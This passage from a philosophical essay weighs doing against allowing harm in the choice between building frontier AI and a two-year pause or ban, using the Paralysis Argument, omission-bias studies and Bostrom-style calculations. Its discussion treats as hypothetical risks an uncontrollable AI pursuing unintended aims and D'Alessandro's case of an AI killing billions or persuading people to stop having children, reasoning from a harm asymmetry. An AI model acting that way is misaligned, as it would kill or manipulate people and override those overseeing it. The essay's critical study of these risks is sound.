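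Building frontier AI will almost certainly lead to the deaths of people in the distant future who would otherwise have lived, but so will banning it. A critic who called building wrong for this reason would have to say the same of a ban. Legislators would travel to vote on it, inspectors would drive to data centres, and thousands of engineers would move to other cities for new jobs and meet different partners there. A company that declined to build would still be acting too, since its staff would go on working at something else.

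If distant deaths of this kind were enough to condemn building, they would condemn the pause too. Neither side could easily claim to cause fewer of them, because both building and a ban would soon change the identity of nearly everyone who will ever live. The numbers would differ only if one option led to a much larger future population.

We can therefore test an argument against building AI by replacing "building AI" with "banning AI" or "opening a railway". If the argument works equally well, it is not an objection to AI in particular.

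### Ignoring what nobody can foresee

Most people would at first say that nobody alive today is to blame for a car crash 200 years from now. James Lenman defended a similar view in 2000. According to MacAskill and Mogensen, he thinks we should ordinarily disregard effects that even an ideally conscientious person could not foresee, and concentrate on living decently with the people around us.

They reply that Lenman needs a sensible line between foreseeable and unforeseeable effects, and they cannot find one. If an effect is foreseeable only when we can know that it will happen, a drunk driver may ignore the pedestrians he will probably miss. A fixed threshold of probability fails in the Button case. If Lenman instead lowered the threshold for worse harms, he would be weighing harms by their probability, as the Paralysis Argument does.

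Unruh finds a further ambiguity. We cannot predict whom an errand will kill, or when, but we can predict that it will kill somebody. She compares this with pouring a chemical into a well, knowing only that it will one day turn poisonous. You would have a strong reason not to do it, even though you knew nothing about the victims or how they would die.

MacAskill and Mogensen also reject three replies from earlier sections: that the victims would not otherwise have existed, that other people's choices come between our actions and the harm, and that everyone's prospects improve.

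### Harm from keeping still

Another reply denies the second premise. In Jonathan Bennett's Earthquake case, a tremor throws you on top of someone, who will suffocate unless you move. If you stay there, you don't merely allow her death. So keeping still can be a way of doing harm, and perhaps we do harm in this way when we stay at home to avoid shaping the future.

Bennett's test counts how many of the ways we could have moved would have led to the outcome. By this test, you seem to make the exact future that follows happen when you sit still, just as you do when you drive to the shop, because almost anything else you did would have led to a different future. The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing then gives you no reason to prefer sitting still.

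MacAskill and Mogensen answer that you can make a whole history happen while only allowing each event in it. Suppose that if you sit still, accidents will happen on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday. Each of your other options leads to exactly two of these accidents, and each possible pair results from a third of those options. Any one accident would then have happened under two-thirds of your other options, so on Bennett's test you only allow it. But all three happen only if you sit still, so by sitting still you make the whole series happen. MacAskill and Mogensen admit that this is hard to grasp.

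They also doubt Bennett's test because of a well-known case called Explosion. Henry is in a sealed room where electric dust is falling. If he stays still, the dust will complete a circuit and set off a bomb that kills Bill. Almost any movement would disturb the dust and prevent this, so on Bennett's test Henry makes Bill die if he stays still. Yet if he lies there daydreaming, he seems only to have let Bill die. Quinn added a version in which Henry is holding a net that will catch five falling people only if he keeps it exactly where it is. It seems permissible for him to keep still to save the five, though it is not normally permissible to kill one person to save five.

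MacAskill and Mogensen are not sure why Earthquake is different, so they are not fully confident that their argument implies we should stay immobile. If it doesn't, they think it implies something almost as bleak, such as that we should give in to every impulse and never plan anything.

Suppose instead that we do harm whether we move or not. Unruh points out that we should then presumably do as little harm as we can, which could mean devoting our lives to the welfare of future people. So this reply would not restore our permission to live ordinary lives, but building AI and pausing it would at least be morally alike with respect to unforeseeable deaths.

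### Harm that nobody intends

Chappell (2021), in *The Paralysis of Deontology?*, takes up David O'Brien's suggestion of appealing to the Doctrine of Double Effect, which says that harm we intend, either as an end or as a means, is harder to justify than harm we only foresee. Someone who drives to the shop for milk does not intend anybody's death, either as an end or as a means of getting the milk. If only intended harms carry extra weight, the Paralysis Argument fails.

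But the driver in Rescue does not intend the walker's death either, since she would be delighted to find the path empty. Chappell notes that people who think she must stop will probably also want a harm-benefit asymmetry, which brings the problem back. He adds that a 2014 paper by Nye, which made a very similar argument to MacAskill and Mogensen's, also contains objections to this reply.

Critics of AI have their own reason to be wary of giving extra weight only to intended harms. No company intends a catastrophe, so the danger from AI would get no extra weight. Critics could still argue that the expected harm exceeds the expected benefit, but they could not appeal to the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing.

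Chappell suspects that our intuitions about these cases depend mostly on how vivid the victim is. We can picture the walker on the path, but not someone who dies in 200 years because of a traffic delay. If vividness is a poor reason for giving a harm extra weight, the walker's death may not deserve extra weight. This should worry anyone who finds Maya's hunger more troubling than the deaths that follow from a trip to the shops, because Maya, unlike those victims, has a name and a birth year.

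### Unruh's solution

Unruh accepts that errands do harm in the distant future, and that we may normally impose only small risks on other people. An errand that is almost certain to kill someone eventually exceeds that limit. She resolves this by arguing that the errand puts nobody in more danger.

She compares three cases about a rock on a motorway bridge. In the first, Ann balances the rock on the rail, where it will very probably fall into the traffic. In the second, the rock is already there and Ann fails to remove it. The Doctrine explains why it is worse to put the rock there than to leave it. In the third, Ann swaps the rock for an identical one, which is just as likely to fall but will probably fall at a different moment and hit a different car. If it kills a driver, Ann has done harm to that driver, even though the drivers were in exactly as much danger before she arrived.

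Unruh thinks errands are like swapping the rock. For anyone who will live 200 years from now, your drive is as likely to prevent their early death as to cause it, so it leaves their risk unchanged. Unruh thinks this weakens the reason against the drive, much as Woollard thinks harm is easier to justify when it leaves nobody worse off.

A weaker reason would not be enough, though, because even a slight reason against each of a thousand deaths could add up to a strong one. So she also needs to show that the reason against going out is no stronger than the reason against staying in. She argues that staying in does not reduce anyone's risk, since it is as likely to prevent a rescue as a death. She sees no basis for the usual difference between doing and allowing when going out does not increase anyone's risk and staying in does not reduce it. D'Alessandro (2024) quotes her 2023 version of this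 claim in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* and thinks it is the correct answer to the Paralysis Argument.

Unruh argues that an act can be permissible even when you know that somebody will die because of it. In a sequel to her vaccination case, an officer can take the vaccine from either of two stores, which contain the same proportion of contaminated vials. The second store is slightly more convenient, but if she uses it, different people will fall ill. Surely she may use it. In another case, a demon makes you choose between driving to the supermarket and firing a gun at a sleeping stranger's hand. The gun has so many chambers that it will almost certainly not go off. If somebody's eventual death as a result of the drive counted heavily against driving, you should shoot at the stranger, which is hard to believe.

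Unruh agrees that it matters afterwards who caused a harm, because the victim may have a claim to compensation. Knowing that such claims will arise can also oblige us to take precautions. But someone who drives to the shop cannot take precautions for unknown people centuries from now, and any precaution would also harm people no one could foresee.

*The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases* discusses a case from Kacper Kowalczyk that raises a problem for solutions like Unruh's. A train is about to kill two people, and you could stop it by pushing a third person off a footbridge. All three are inside suitcases, and you don't know who is where. Pushing would lower each person's chance of dying from two in three to one in three. A view that considers only each person's overall risk therefore implies that you should push, which most believers in the Doctrine think is wrong.

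Unruh can answer as she did about the ambulance. Pushing raises each person's risk of one particular harm, being pushed to their death, from zero to one in three, and a lower risk of being hit on the track does not cancel that increase. An errand passes this stricter test because we have no reason to expect it to make any particular kind of harm more likely. Her solution to the Paralysis Argument still seems to work, if we may distinguish harms this finely.

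### Ripples and dangers

Unruh's solution suggests how to judge frontier AI. Both building and pausing will change who exists, and so lead to countless deaths and rescues that no one can foresee. Building also carries the specific risk that a system will pursue an aim its makers did not intend and be too powerful to stop. This risk is more like the chemical in the well than the drive to the shop, because we have reasons to expect harm from such a system and no comparable reason to expect that it would save everyone's life by going out of control.

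A pause has specific dangers too. Officials might misuse the monitoring system, or a secret project might go ahead with less care than the companies it replaced. These dangers should count against a pause just as the specific dangers of building count against building, but the ripple effects of either choice should not count against it.

This separation avoids the objection to Lenman because it does not need a threshold. We only have to ask how bad a harm would be and how much more likely it is under one option than the other. We can leave ripples out of the comparison, however many deaths they involve, because we have no reason to expect more of them under either option.

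But the separation does not defeat the Paralysis Argument by itself. MacAskill and Mogensen assume that unforeseeable harm is equally likely whether we act or keep still, and they say that the Doctrine then counts against acting. Only a view like Unruh's answers this argument. Someone who rejects her view can still use the separation to compare building with a ban, since both involve a great deal of activity, but cannot use it to justify either one over doing nothing.

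A story can make a ripple effect look like a danger. For example, a critic might say that AI companions will make people lonely, and that one day a lonely president will start a war. But AI companions might equally console a president who would otherwise have started one. Without evidence that favours one story over the other, neither should affect the decision. By contrast, we can't dismiss the danger of an uncontrollable system just by imagining a happy ending, because the reasons for expecting harm would remain.

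Unruh's solution is harder to apply to people not yet conceived. Building AI does not raise Maya's risk, since she would not otherwise have existed, so the solution, read strictly, might excuse the company that leaves her hungry. Critics who want to use the solution have a stronger case if they appeal to the eight billion people alive today, whose risk certainly rises.

### Living for posterity

MacAskill and Mogensen think believers in the Doctrine have a better way to avoid paralysis. The Paralysis Argument sets a small foreseeable good, such as a pint of milk, against enormous unforeseeable harms. It does not work against people who are trying to improve the whole long-run future, for example by making it less likely that an engineered pandemic will wipe out humanity, because the good they hope to do is on the same scale as the harm they might do.

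The drawback is that only such acts are permissible. In MacAskill and Mogensen's words, "your every motion must be at the service of posterity". Believers in the Doctrine could no longer object, as they often do, that consequentialism is too demanding. MacAskill and Mogensen already had little regard for that objection. They point out that consequentialists reach a similar conclusion, and quote a 2013 estimate by Bostrom that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. At that rate, a pause that cut the risk of extinction by a full percentage point would be worth at least 100 trillion lives, vastly more than the 124 million people who die during those two years.

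Advocates of a pause can therefore invoke this duty to prevent extinction, but not to protect illustrators from competition. Builders can invoke it if they expect AI to protect humanity from war and disease for centuries to come. They cannot invoke it on behalf of today's patients alone, so Bostrom's 2026 argument for building, which leaves out later generations, would not qualify. A company also could not use it to excuse everything it sells, because a model that designs vaccines might serve future generations, but one that writes shoe advertisements probably doesn't.

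People on both sides can sincerely claim to be working for the long-run future, so the duty does not favour either side. They still have to find out whether building now or waiting would make that future better. Their sincerity is not evidence about this, and a company that works only for the good of future people could still do them enormous harm if it misjudges the danger.

Unruh thinks a more modest duty is enough. Our acts inevitably affect the future, so we should help set up political and economic systems that make those effects less harmful, and collective agents may have limited obligations to do so. This seems a more sensible demand on a government deciding about AI, and it does not forbid everyday acts such as the inspectors' trip home.

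### When extinction looks acceptable

A test that forbids too much can also make human extinction look attractive. D'Alessandro raises this problem when asking which moral principles we should give AI systems, but it arises for people who use those principles too.

D'Alessandro builds on David Benatar, who argues that most human lives are very bad, that having children is therefore wrong, and that humanity should die out, preferably soon. D'Alessandro shows that a strong harm-benefit asymmetry can support the same conclusion without so gloomy a view of life. Parents cause a child to have both pains and pleasures. If doing harm is permissible only when the benefits are dramatically greater, and the pleasures of a typical life are not dramatically greater than its pains, then having children is wrong. Extinction would prevent all later harm, and on this view the loss of all later benefits would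 matter much less.

The same reasoning applies to deaths. The eight billion people alive today will all die eventually, and so will the roughly 130 million born each year. If whoever keeps humanity going is responsible for the deaths of people born later, then about 62 years of births would add more deaths than immediate extinction would cause.

This does not show that the asymmetry permits anyone to kill everybody. Killing is itself doing harm, and most believers in the Doctrine think we should avoid doing harm ourselves, even when it would prevent others from doing more. But D'Alessandro thinks a powerful AI system might reach a different conclusion if it predicted that people would use it to create vast numbers of new lives. It might kill about 10<sup>10</sup> people to avoid helping to create 10<sup>23</sup> or more. Or it might persuade us to stop having children, without directly harming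 anyone.

Critics who rely on a strong asymmetry object to building AI because it might cause extinction, but their own principle may count extinction as a way of preventing harm. They have a good reply when the extinction is violent, since it would kill eight billion people who want to live. But that reply does not cover an extinction in which people grow so fond of AI companions that they gradually stop having children. Anyone appalled by that must care about something other than the harm people suffer.

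The problem also affects MacAskill and Mogensen's proposed solution. People who work to prevent extinction make more centuries of human life possible, with all the suffering those centuries contain. If the asymmetry is strong enough, their work is permissible only if the future is likely to be overwhelmingly good.

A believer in the asymmetry can dispute D'Alessandro's premises. Perhaps most lives contain far more good than harm. Or perhaps, as Gardner thinks, parents do not cause their child's death merely by having the child. If so, those who keep humanity going do not cause future people's deaths either.

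D'Alessandro also considers a weaker asymmetry, which gives a harm only twice the weight of an equal benefit. Having children would then be permissible if the expected benefits were at least double the harms. He worries that such a view is hard to tell apart from consequentialism. In Rescue, for example, if killing one person counts only twice as heavily as saving one, the driver should run over the walker to save five. Forbidding the killing requires a weight of more than five, but then no one may have a child unless the child's life will contain more than five times as much good as harm.

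The difficulty comes from using the same weight for both cases. The walker would die for other people, whereas the pains and pleasures of a child's life belong to the same person. We can reasonably demand much more before sacrificing one person for others than before giving someone a life with ordinary troubles. Frontier AI falls between these cases because people alive today would bear its risks and also share in its cures, though some who would die in a catastrophe would have gained very little from those cures.

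## Weighing harm done against harm allowed, with numbers

Building frontier AI might cause deaths, and pausing might allow others. Anyone who thinks that causing harm counts for more than allowing it has to say how much more before comparing the two. Let *w* be the number of allowed deaths that count as much as one caused death. If *w* is 1, the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing is false. If *w* is 10, we may not kill one person to save nine others, but we may kill one to save eleven.

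### Whether *w* is more than 1

James Rachels argued in 1975 that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. He imagined two men who each want a young cousin dead. Smith drowns the boy in the bath. Jones arrives with the same plan, finds the boy already unconscious under the water and lets him drown. Most people struggle to see any moral difference between the two men.

In a reply included in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frances Kamm supposes that killing one of the men would bring the boy back to life. She thinks we could kill Smith but not Jones, which suggests that there is a moral difference between killing and letting die after all. In another of her cases, a bystander could turn a runaway trolley away from five people and onto a side track with five others. The bystander clearly must leave the trolley alone, but the choice would not matter if killing were no worse than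 letting die. So *w* seems to be more than 1, though perhaps only slightly.

Finding a value that fits every case is harder. Most people think the bystander may turn the trolley from five people onto one, which implies that *w* is at most five. Most also think the driver in Rescue may not run over one person to save five, which implies that *w* is at least five. Kamm holds that the same factor can matter more in one context than in another, so a value of *w* that suits trolley cases may not suit AI companies. It is safer to ask how large *w* would have to be to change the verdict on AI, and whether there is good reason to think it is that large.

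Cases like these also don't explain why killing should be worse. Quinn explains this by saying that a person's body belongs to that person. If other people could damage your body whenever this prevented a greater harm, your wishes would count for no more than a stranger's in deciding what happened to it. Frances Howard-Snyder called this argument a "funny sort of defense", because it doesn't show why the protection should be a rule against doing harm in particular.

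Woollard tries to fill this gap by describing two ways other people can intrude on what is yours. A driver who runs you over intrudes by harming your body. A stranger whose needs oblige you to give up your car, or your life, intrudes by making a claim on what belongs to you. Woollard argues that nothing is really yours unless you have some protection against both. Others must not damage it without your permission, and you must be free to refuse them the use of it. The Doctrine gives people both protections, but it does not entitle them to protection from everything. If you are caught in the rain while somebody nearby has a spare umbrella, nobody has infringed your authority over your body.

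On this defence, a company whose system kills people has intruded on something that was theirs, while people with cancer have no comparable authority over the company's engineers. The defence also covers future people, who don't have bodies when the company makes its choice but will by the time the system harms them.

Joe Carlsmith doubts that the distinction could matter so much in itself. In *Shouldn't it matter to the victim?*, he imagines that Maria is driving to hospital and will die if she is late. In one case, Wilfred is lying injured by the road and will die unless she stops to help. In the other, Wilfred is healthy but stuck on a narrow bridge, and she can cross only by running him over. According to the Doctrine, Maria may drive past Wilfred in the first case but must give up her own life in the second.

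Suppose that Maria sees Wilfred from too far away to know which case she is in. Her life depends on the difference, but Wilfred does not care about it. He wants to go on living, and would give up nothing he values to die in an avalanche that someone failed to stop rather than one that someone started. Spending money to make sure that any avalanche that killed him was merely allowed would not benefit him, and Carlsmith suggests giving the money to his children instead. It is then unclear for whose sake Maria must die. Wilfred's interest in not being wronged cannot settle this, because we are trying to explain why killing him would wrong him more than letting him die. Carlsmith thinks that if the rule serves nobody, it is hard to see why anyone should obey it.

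The best reply is that Wilfred has an interest in having authority over his body while he is alive, even if he does not care how he dies. People care about this authority separately from their health. A patient can reasonably object to a surgeon who operated on her without asking, even if the operation succeeded. Maria has the same interest, since her life would hardly be her own if she had to give it up whenever a stranger needed her car. Carlsmith considers the view that Maria may save herself in the first case and must not kill Wilfred in the second, but he does not see why the permission and the prohibition belong together. Woollard would answer that a person needs both for their body to belong to them.

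This reply is a good reason to think that *w* is more than 1, but not that it is much more. Wilfred may care about his authority over his body, but he surely cares more about staying alive, and he loses his life in both cases. If the extra weight on killing him comes only from the loss of his authority, it can hardly be a thousand times the weight of his death. Jeff McMahan doubts even much smaller weights. When we must either kill one person or let two die, he finds it hard to believe that how we act on that one occasion matters more than the whole additional life that is lost if we let the two die.

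Carlsmith accepts that there may be practical reasons for a strict rule against doing harm, such as the trust it makes possible, and he does not argue for any particular weighting of harm done against harm allowed. Practical reasons seem especially strong for AI companies, because a company allowed to risk people's lives whenever it calculates that this will save more of them has a large financial stake in the result.

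### How much risk people accept from a vaccine

Psychologists have measured something close to *w* by asking people about vaccines. *Reference points and omission bias* (Baron and Ritov, 1994) describes an experiment the two researchers published in 1990. Participants imagined that their child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying in a flu epidemic. A vaccine would prevent the flu but kill some children. The researchers asked for the highest death rate among vaccinated children at which participants would still vaccinate their own child.

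Someone who cared only about the child's survival would accept any rate below 10 in 10,000. Most participants gave a figure well below 9. Their average was about 5, so they treated one death from the vaccine as equal to about two from the flu, which implies a *w* of about 2. Some participants would accept no risk from the vaccine, which no finite *w* can describe.

Baron and Ritov call the preference for harmful omissions "omission bias" and consider it a mistake. Parents want their child to live, and those who refuse a vaccine that is safer than the disease make the child more likely to die. The bias was much weaker when participants learned that the vaccine would kill only children who would have died of flu anyway. The researchers suggest that this may have led people to see deaths from the vaccine and from flu as the same kind of loss.

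In *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination*, Asch, Baron and colleagues surveyed parents who had faced a real decision about vaccination. They sent questionnaires to 200 subscribers to a magazine that had published articles for and against the whooping cough vaccine, and 103 replied. According to the public radio station KVNF (2015), parents who had vaccinated their children, or meant to, would accept an average of 5.4 deaths per 10,000 from an imaginary flu vaccine when the flu killed 10 per 10,000. Those who objected to the whooping cough vaccine would accept only 2.4. These averages imply a *w* of about 2 for the first group and about 4 for the second.

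Other researchers doubt that most people have this bias. Connolly and Reb (2003), in *Omission Bias in Vaccination Decision*, questioned 103 undergraduates and 192 other adults. A clear majority in both groups chose to vaccinate when the risks of the vaccine and the disease were balanced. Connolly and Reb argue that earlier measures made the bias look more common than it was. In their data, people's choices depended more on which outcome they expected to regret, which led some to favour the vaccine.

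Baron and Ritov (2004), in *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality*, replied with new data in which omission bias appeared again, though some people had the opposite bias, towards action. They concluded that omission bias depends mostly on whether someone causes a harm directly or indirectly, and less on whether they act or do nothing.

A later replication supports the general pattern but does not give a value for *w*. In 1991, Spranca, Minsk and Baron told people about a tennis player who wants his opponent to fall ill before a match. The player either recommends a salad dressing the opponent is allergic to, or says nothing when the opponent chooses it himself. Ten of the 33 participants thought it worse to recommend the dressing, and none thought it worse to stay silent. Jamison and colleagues repeated an experiment from the 1991 study with 313 people in *Action-inaction asymmetries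 in moral scenarios* (2020), and participants again judged harm through action to be more immoral than harm through inaction. FORRT's atlas of replications lists the result as a success in its entry *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*.

None of this shows what *w* ought to be, since the participants could be wrong. But the vaccine case is closer to frontier AI than Rescue is in one respect, because the child who bears the risk also gets the protection. In such cases, people who weigh doing harm more heavily than allowing it seem to weigh it two to four times as heavily, unless they refuse all risk.

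### The two-year pause

In the example from the beginning, building frontier AI now carries a 5% risk of human extinction, and a two-year pause would cut this to 4%. About 8.3 billion people are alive, so the pause would avoid 83 million expected deaths that the builders would otherwise cause.

At 170,000 deaths a day, about 124 million people die in two years. If the builders went ahead now, AI would have a 95% chance of saving these people and a 5% chance of killing them along with everyone else. The pause therefore allows about 118 million expected deaths that building now would prevent.

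With equal weights (*w* = 1), building now is better, because 118 million is more than 83 million. The pause becomes better when 83 million × *w* is greater than 118 million, which happens once *w* passes about 1.4. Most of the weights from the vaccine studies are higher than this.

The result depends on all of these assumptions:

- The risk really is 5% now and 4% in two years, and nobody else builds a dangerous system in the meantime.
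- Nothing else causes extinction during the pause.
- If AI works, it ends all deaths, and ordinary medicine would not have prevented any of them by then.
- A catastrophe would kill everyone at once, and the population stays at 8.3 billion until then.
- Every death counts equally, however many years the person had left.
- The builders do the harm if their system kills people, and whoever pauses only allows the deaths from disease.
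- People who would never exist because of extinction do not count.

Small changes to the assumptions make a large difference.

| Version of the example | Expected done deaths that the pause avoids | Expected deaths that the pause allows | *w* at which the pause becomes better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 83 million | 118 million | 1.4 |
| The pause cuts the risk to 3% | 166 million | 118 million | 0.7 |
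| The pause cuts the risk only to 4.5% | 42 million | 118 million | 2.8 |
| AI would prevent only half of all deaths | 83 million | 59 million | 0.7 |
| It takes ten years to cut the risk to 4% | 83 million | 590 million | 7.1 |

Where the last column is below 1, the pause is better even if doing harm is no worse than allowing it. Someone who is sure that *w* is 2 could still favor either building or pausing, depending on how fast safety research reduces the risk.

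How quickly the cures reach patients matters less. Suppose they would arrive ten years after the planned launch. A two-year pause would delay them to year 12, and the people they would have saved in those two years would still die because of the pause, unless ordinary medicine could save them by then.

The assumption about who does harm matters more. A laboratory that declines to build only allows people to die of disease, but a government that bans AI may do some of the harm itself, for instance by taking away systems that hospitals already use. If the government did half of the harm during the pause, that half would get the extra weight too, and the ban would be better only if *w* were above about 2.5. If it did more than about 70% of the harm, no value of *w* would make the ban better.

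### Bostrom's 1,400 years

Bostrom uses life-years instead of deaths in his simplest model. If people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, launching immediately gives more expected life-years than never launching at any risk of extinction below about 97%.

Bostrom's model doesn't include *w*, but we can add it by counting each year of life lost in a catastrophe *w* times. Compared with never launching, a successful launch gives each person an extra 1,360 years, and a fatal one takes away 40. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching is worth the risk when (1 − *x*) × 1,360 is greater than *x* × 40*w*, or when *x* is below 1,360 / (1,360 + 40*w*).

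Bostrom also considers the possibility that superintelligence would extend people's remaining lives only from 40 years to 60. The same method then gives a break-even risk of 20 / (20 + 40*w*).

| *w* | Break-even risk if AI extends life to 1,400 years | Break-even risk if AI extends life to 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 33% |
| 10 | 77% | 5% |
| 100 | 25% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 0.05% |

If people could expect to live for 1,400 years, *w* would have to be about 646 at a 5% risk for never launching to be better than launching immediately. None of the arguments for giving extra weight to harm done supports a weight that high. If AI would add only 20 years, *w* would have to be about 9.5, which is not much more than the driver in Rescue needs to justify stopping. Critics who want a permanent ban therefore do better to question the 1,400 years than to insist on an enormous *w*.

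They could also question whether a person's thousandth year matters as much as their fiftieth. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubles their remaining years or kills them at once. In a later model, he gives less weight to each additional year. Applying his figure for that weighting to the simple model lowers the break-even risk from 97% to about 93% when *w* is 1, and from 25% to about 11% when *w* is 100.

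In a footnote, Bostrom says that the risk in the simple model could be taken as the expected fraction of the population that dies at launch. A 96% chance of killing everyone then counts the same as certainly killing 96% of people. With equal weights, a launch that was sure to kill 96 people out of every 100 would still raise average life expectancy, because the other four would live for 1,400 years. Bostrom does not recommend such a launch, and says that his analysis does not support any particular policy on its own. It would be monstrous, and so would killing one person in five for the same purpose, which the formula allows even when *w* is 100. Anyone who agrees must either choose a far higher *w* or deny that any multiplier can express what is wrong with killing.

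Whether we count deaths or years also matters for the two-year pause. Each of the 118 million people who die during the pause loses about 1,400 years that AI would have given them. Each of the 83 million people whom the pause saves from being killed keeps about 1,400 years, of which only 40 do not depend on AI. If the extra weight applies only to those 40 years, *w* has to reach about 16 before the pause is better. If it applies to all 1,400, the figure is 1.4 again. The lower figure seems more reasonable for a short pause, because someone killed by a launch today loses the life she would have had, including the benefits of a safer launch two years later.

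Bostrom's models of when to launch overstate the harm of waiting, at least for short pauses. They turn the average of 40 remaining years of life into a constant death rate of one person in 40 each year. In a population of 8.3 billion, that would mean about 205 million deaths in the first year, over three times the 62 million implied by Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 a day. At an initial risk of 5%, waiting is better under his formula only if safety research is cutting the risk by more than about 37% a year. With the real death rate, the threshold would be about 12%. In the shared example the risk falls by about 11% a year, so launching at once is clearly better under his formula, but the two options are nearly equal with the real death rate.

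### Adding people not yet born

Bostrom counts only people who already exist, as does every calculation here so far. Whether including future people changes the results depends partly on what counts as harming someone. A builder can harm people who would not otherwise have existed on the causal account of harm, but not on the counterfactual account.

Because extinction leaves no later people to harm, the two accounts give the same result for the two-year pause if the catastrophe is extinction, and *w* must still exceed about 1.4.

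Suppose instead that the danger is lasting damage. The system would harm no one now alive, but it would cause one in ten of the people born over the next two centuries to die early. At 130 million births a year, that is 2.6 billion early deaths, and a pause that cut the risk by one percentage point would avoid 26 million of them in expectation. On the causal account, the pause is better if *w* is above about 4.5. On the counterfactual account, the system harms hardly any of these people, so *w* applies to almost no one and even a very large value would not justify the pause.

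Counting future people can also make a ban look worse. Under a permanent ban, everyone alive today eventually dies, whereas building would have had a 95% chance of saving them. The ban therefore allows about 7.9 billion expected deaths and avoids 415 million that the builders would have caused, so *w* has to be more than 19 for the ban to come out better. Another 26 billion people born over the next two centuries would also die without AI's cures. If we accept the causal account and count their deaths as harms the ban allows, the threshold rises to about 79.

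| Choice | Counterfactual account | Causal account |
|---|---|---|
| Build now or in two years, with a risk of extinction | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Build now or in two years, with a risk of lasting damage | Almost no done harm to multiply | 4.5 |
| Build now or never, with a risk of extinction | 19 | 79, if the ban allows later people's deaths |

A critic who adopts the causal account to protect future people from lasting damage therefore makes a permanent ban harder to defend.

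Neither account includes the people who would never be born if humanity went extinct. If we counted only the 26 billion people due to be born over the next two centuries, and treated each missing life as equal to a death, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth 260 million lives. That is more than twice the 118 million people who would die during the pause, so pausing would be better even if *w* were 1.

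In 2003, Bostrom himself defended a much larger loss of this kind, arguing from a utilitarian point of view that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth delaying technological progress by more than 10 million years. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a civilisation that spread among them would lose only a small share of its future by starting late. Even if it lasted only a billion years, it would lose 1% of its future to a delay of 10 million years, but all of it to extinction.

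The two papers answer different questions. In 2003, Bostrom counted everyone who might ever live, while in 2026 he deliberately counts only people alive now. Critics of rapid development can rely on the 2003 argument without giving more weight to harm done than to harm allowed, provided they agree that creating happy people is about as important as saving them. Someone who rejects that premise can accept the later paper and ignore the earlier one. The 2003 argument does not support a permanent ban, because if humanity never developed the technology, it would lose nearly all of the future that the delay was supposed to protect.

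### When the stakes are vast on both sides

Many believers in the Doctrine hold a threshold view rather than applying a fixed multiplier. On this view, the rule against doing harm is strict in ordinary cases but gives way when enough is at stake. Carlsmith says that most deontologists, who believe in such rules, hold a view of this kind. Woollard also thinks that strong enough reasons can override a person's authority over what is theirs. For example, you may have to drive a stranger with a heart attack to hospital even if this seriously damages your car. But she thinks this authority must keep some force in emergencies, or it would be little more than nominal, and so Bob is not permitted to kill Victor even to save himself.

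Philosophers usually illustrate threshold views by weighing a small harm against a disaster, such as killing one innocent person to save a city. With AI, building and pausing could each lead to disaster, so high stakes alone are not enough to decide between them.

Suppose the rule lapses whenever at least a million lives depend on breaking it. It would then lapse for building frontier AI, since 118 million lives depend on not waiting two years. We would give lives on both sides equal weight, and building would be better because 118 million is more than the 83 million on the other side. If we also counted the people whom extinction would prevent from existing, pausing would be better.

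Or suppose the rule lapses only when breaking it would prevent many times more harm than it would cause. The size of the stakes would then make no difference by itself. Building now prevents only about 1.4 deaths for each additional death it can be expected to cause. That ratio is far too low to justify killing, so the rule would still apply and would favour the pause.

A threshold based on proportion fits our judgements better. Many people would accept killing one person to save a million, but hardly anyone would accept killing 900,000 to save a million, even though both would save the same number of people. Most people who hold a threshold view should therefore favour a two-year pause in this example, even if they consider 118 million deaths a catastrophe.

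Counting deaths and counting years of life may lead to different conclusions about a permanent ban. Building now prevents 19 expected deaths for each one it causes and, if Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years is right, adds 646 expected years of life for each one it takes. Someone who would kill one person to save a hundred, but not to save twenty, would forbid building if they counted deaths and permit it if they counted years.

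Threshold views also apply to the harm governments do when they enforce a ban. If high enough stakes can justify doing harm, they might justify switching off a system that a hospital uses, or even attacking an illegal data centre. But the harm would have to be proportionate to the stakes, as it would for builders. The prospect of saving 83 million lives could justify imprisoning some engineers, but not starting a war likely to kill as many people.
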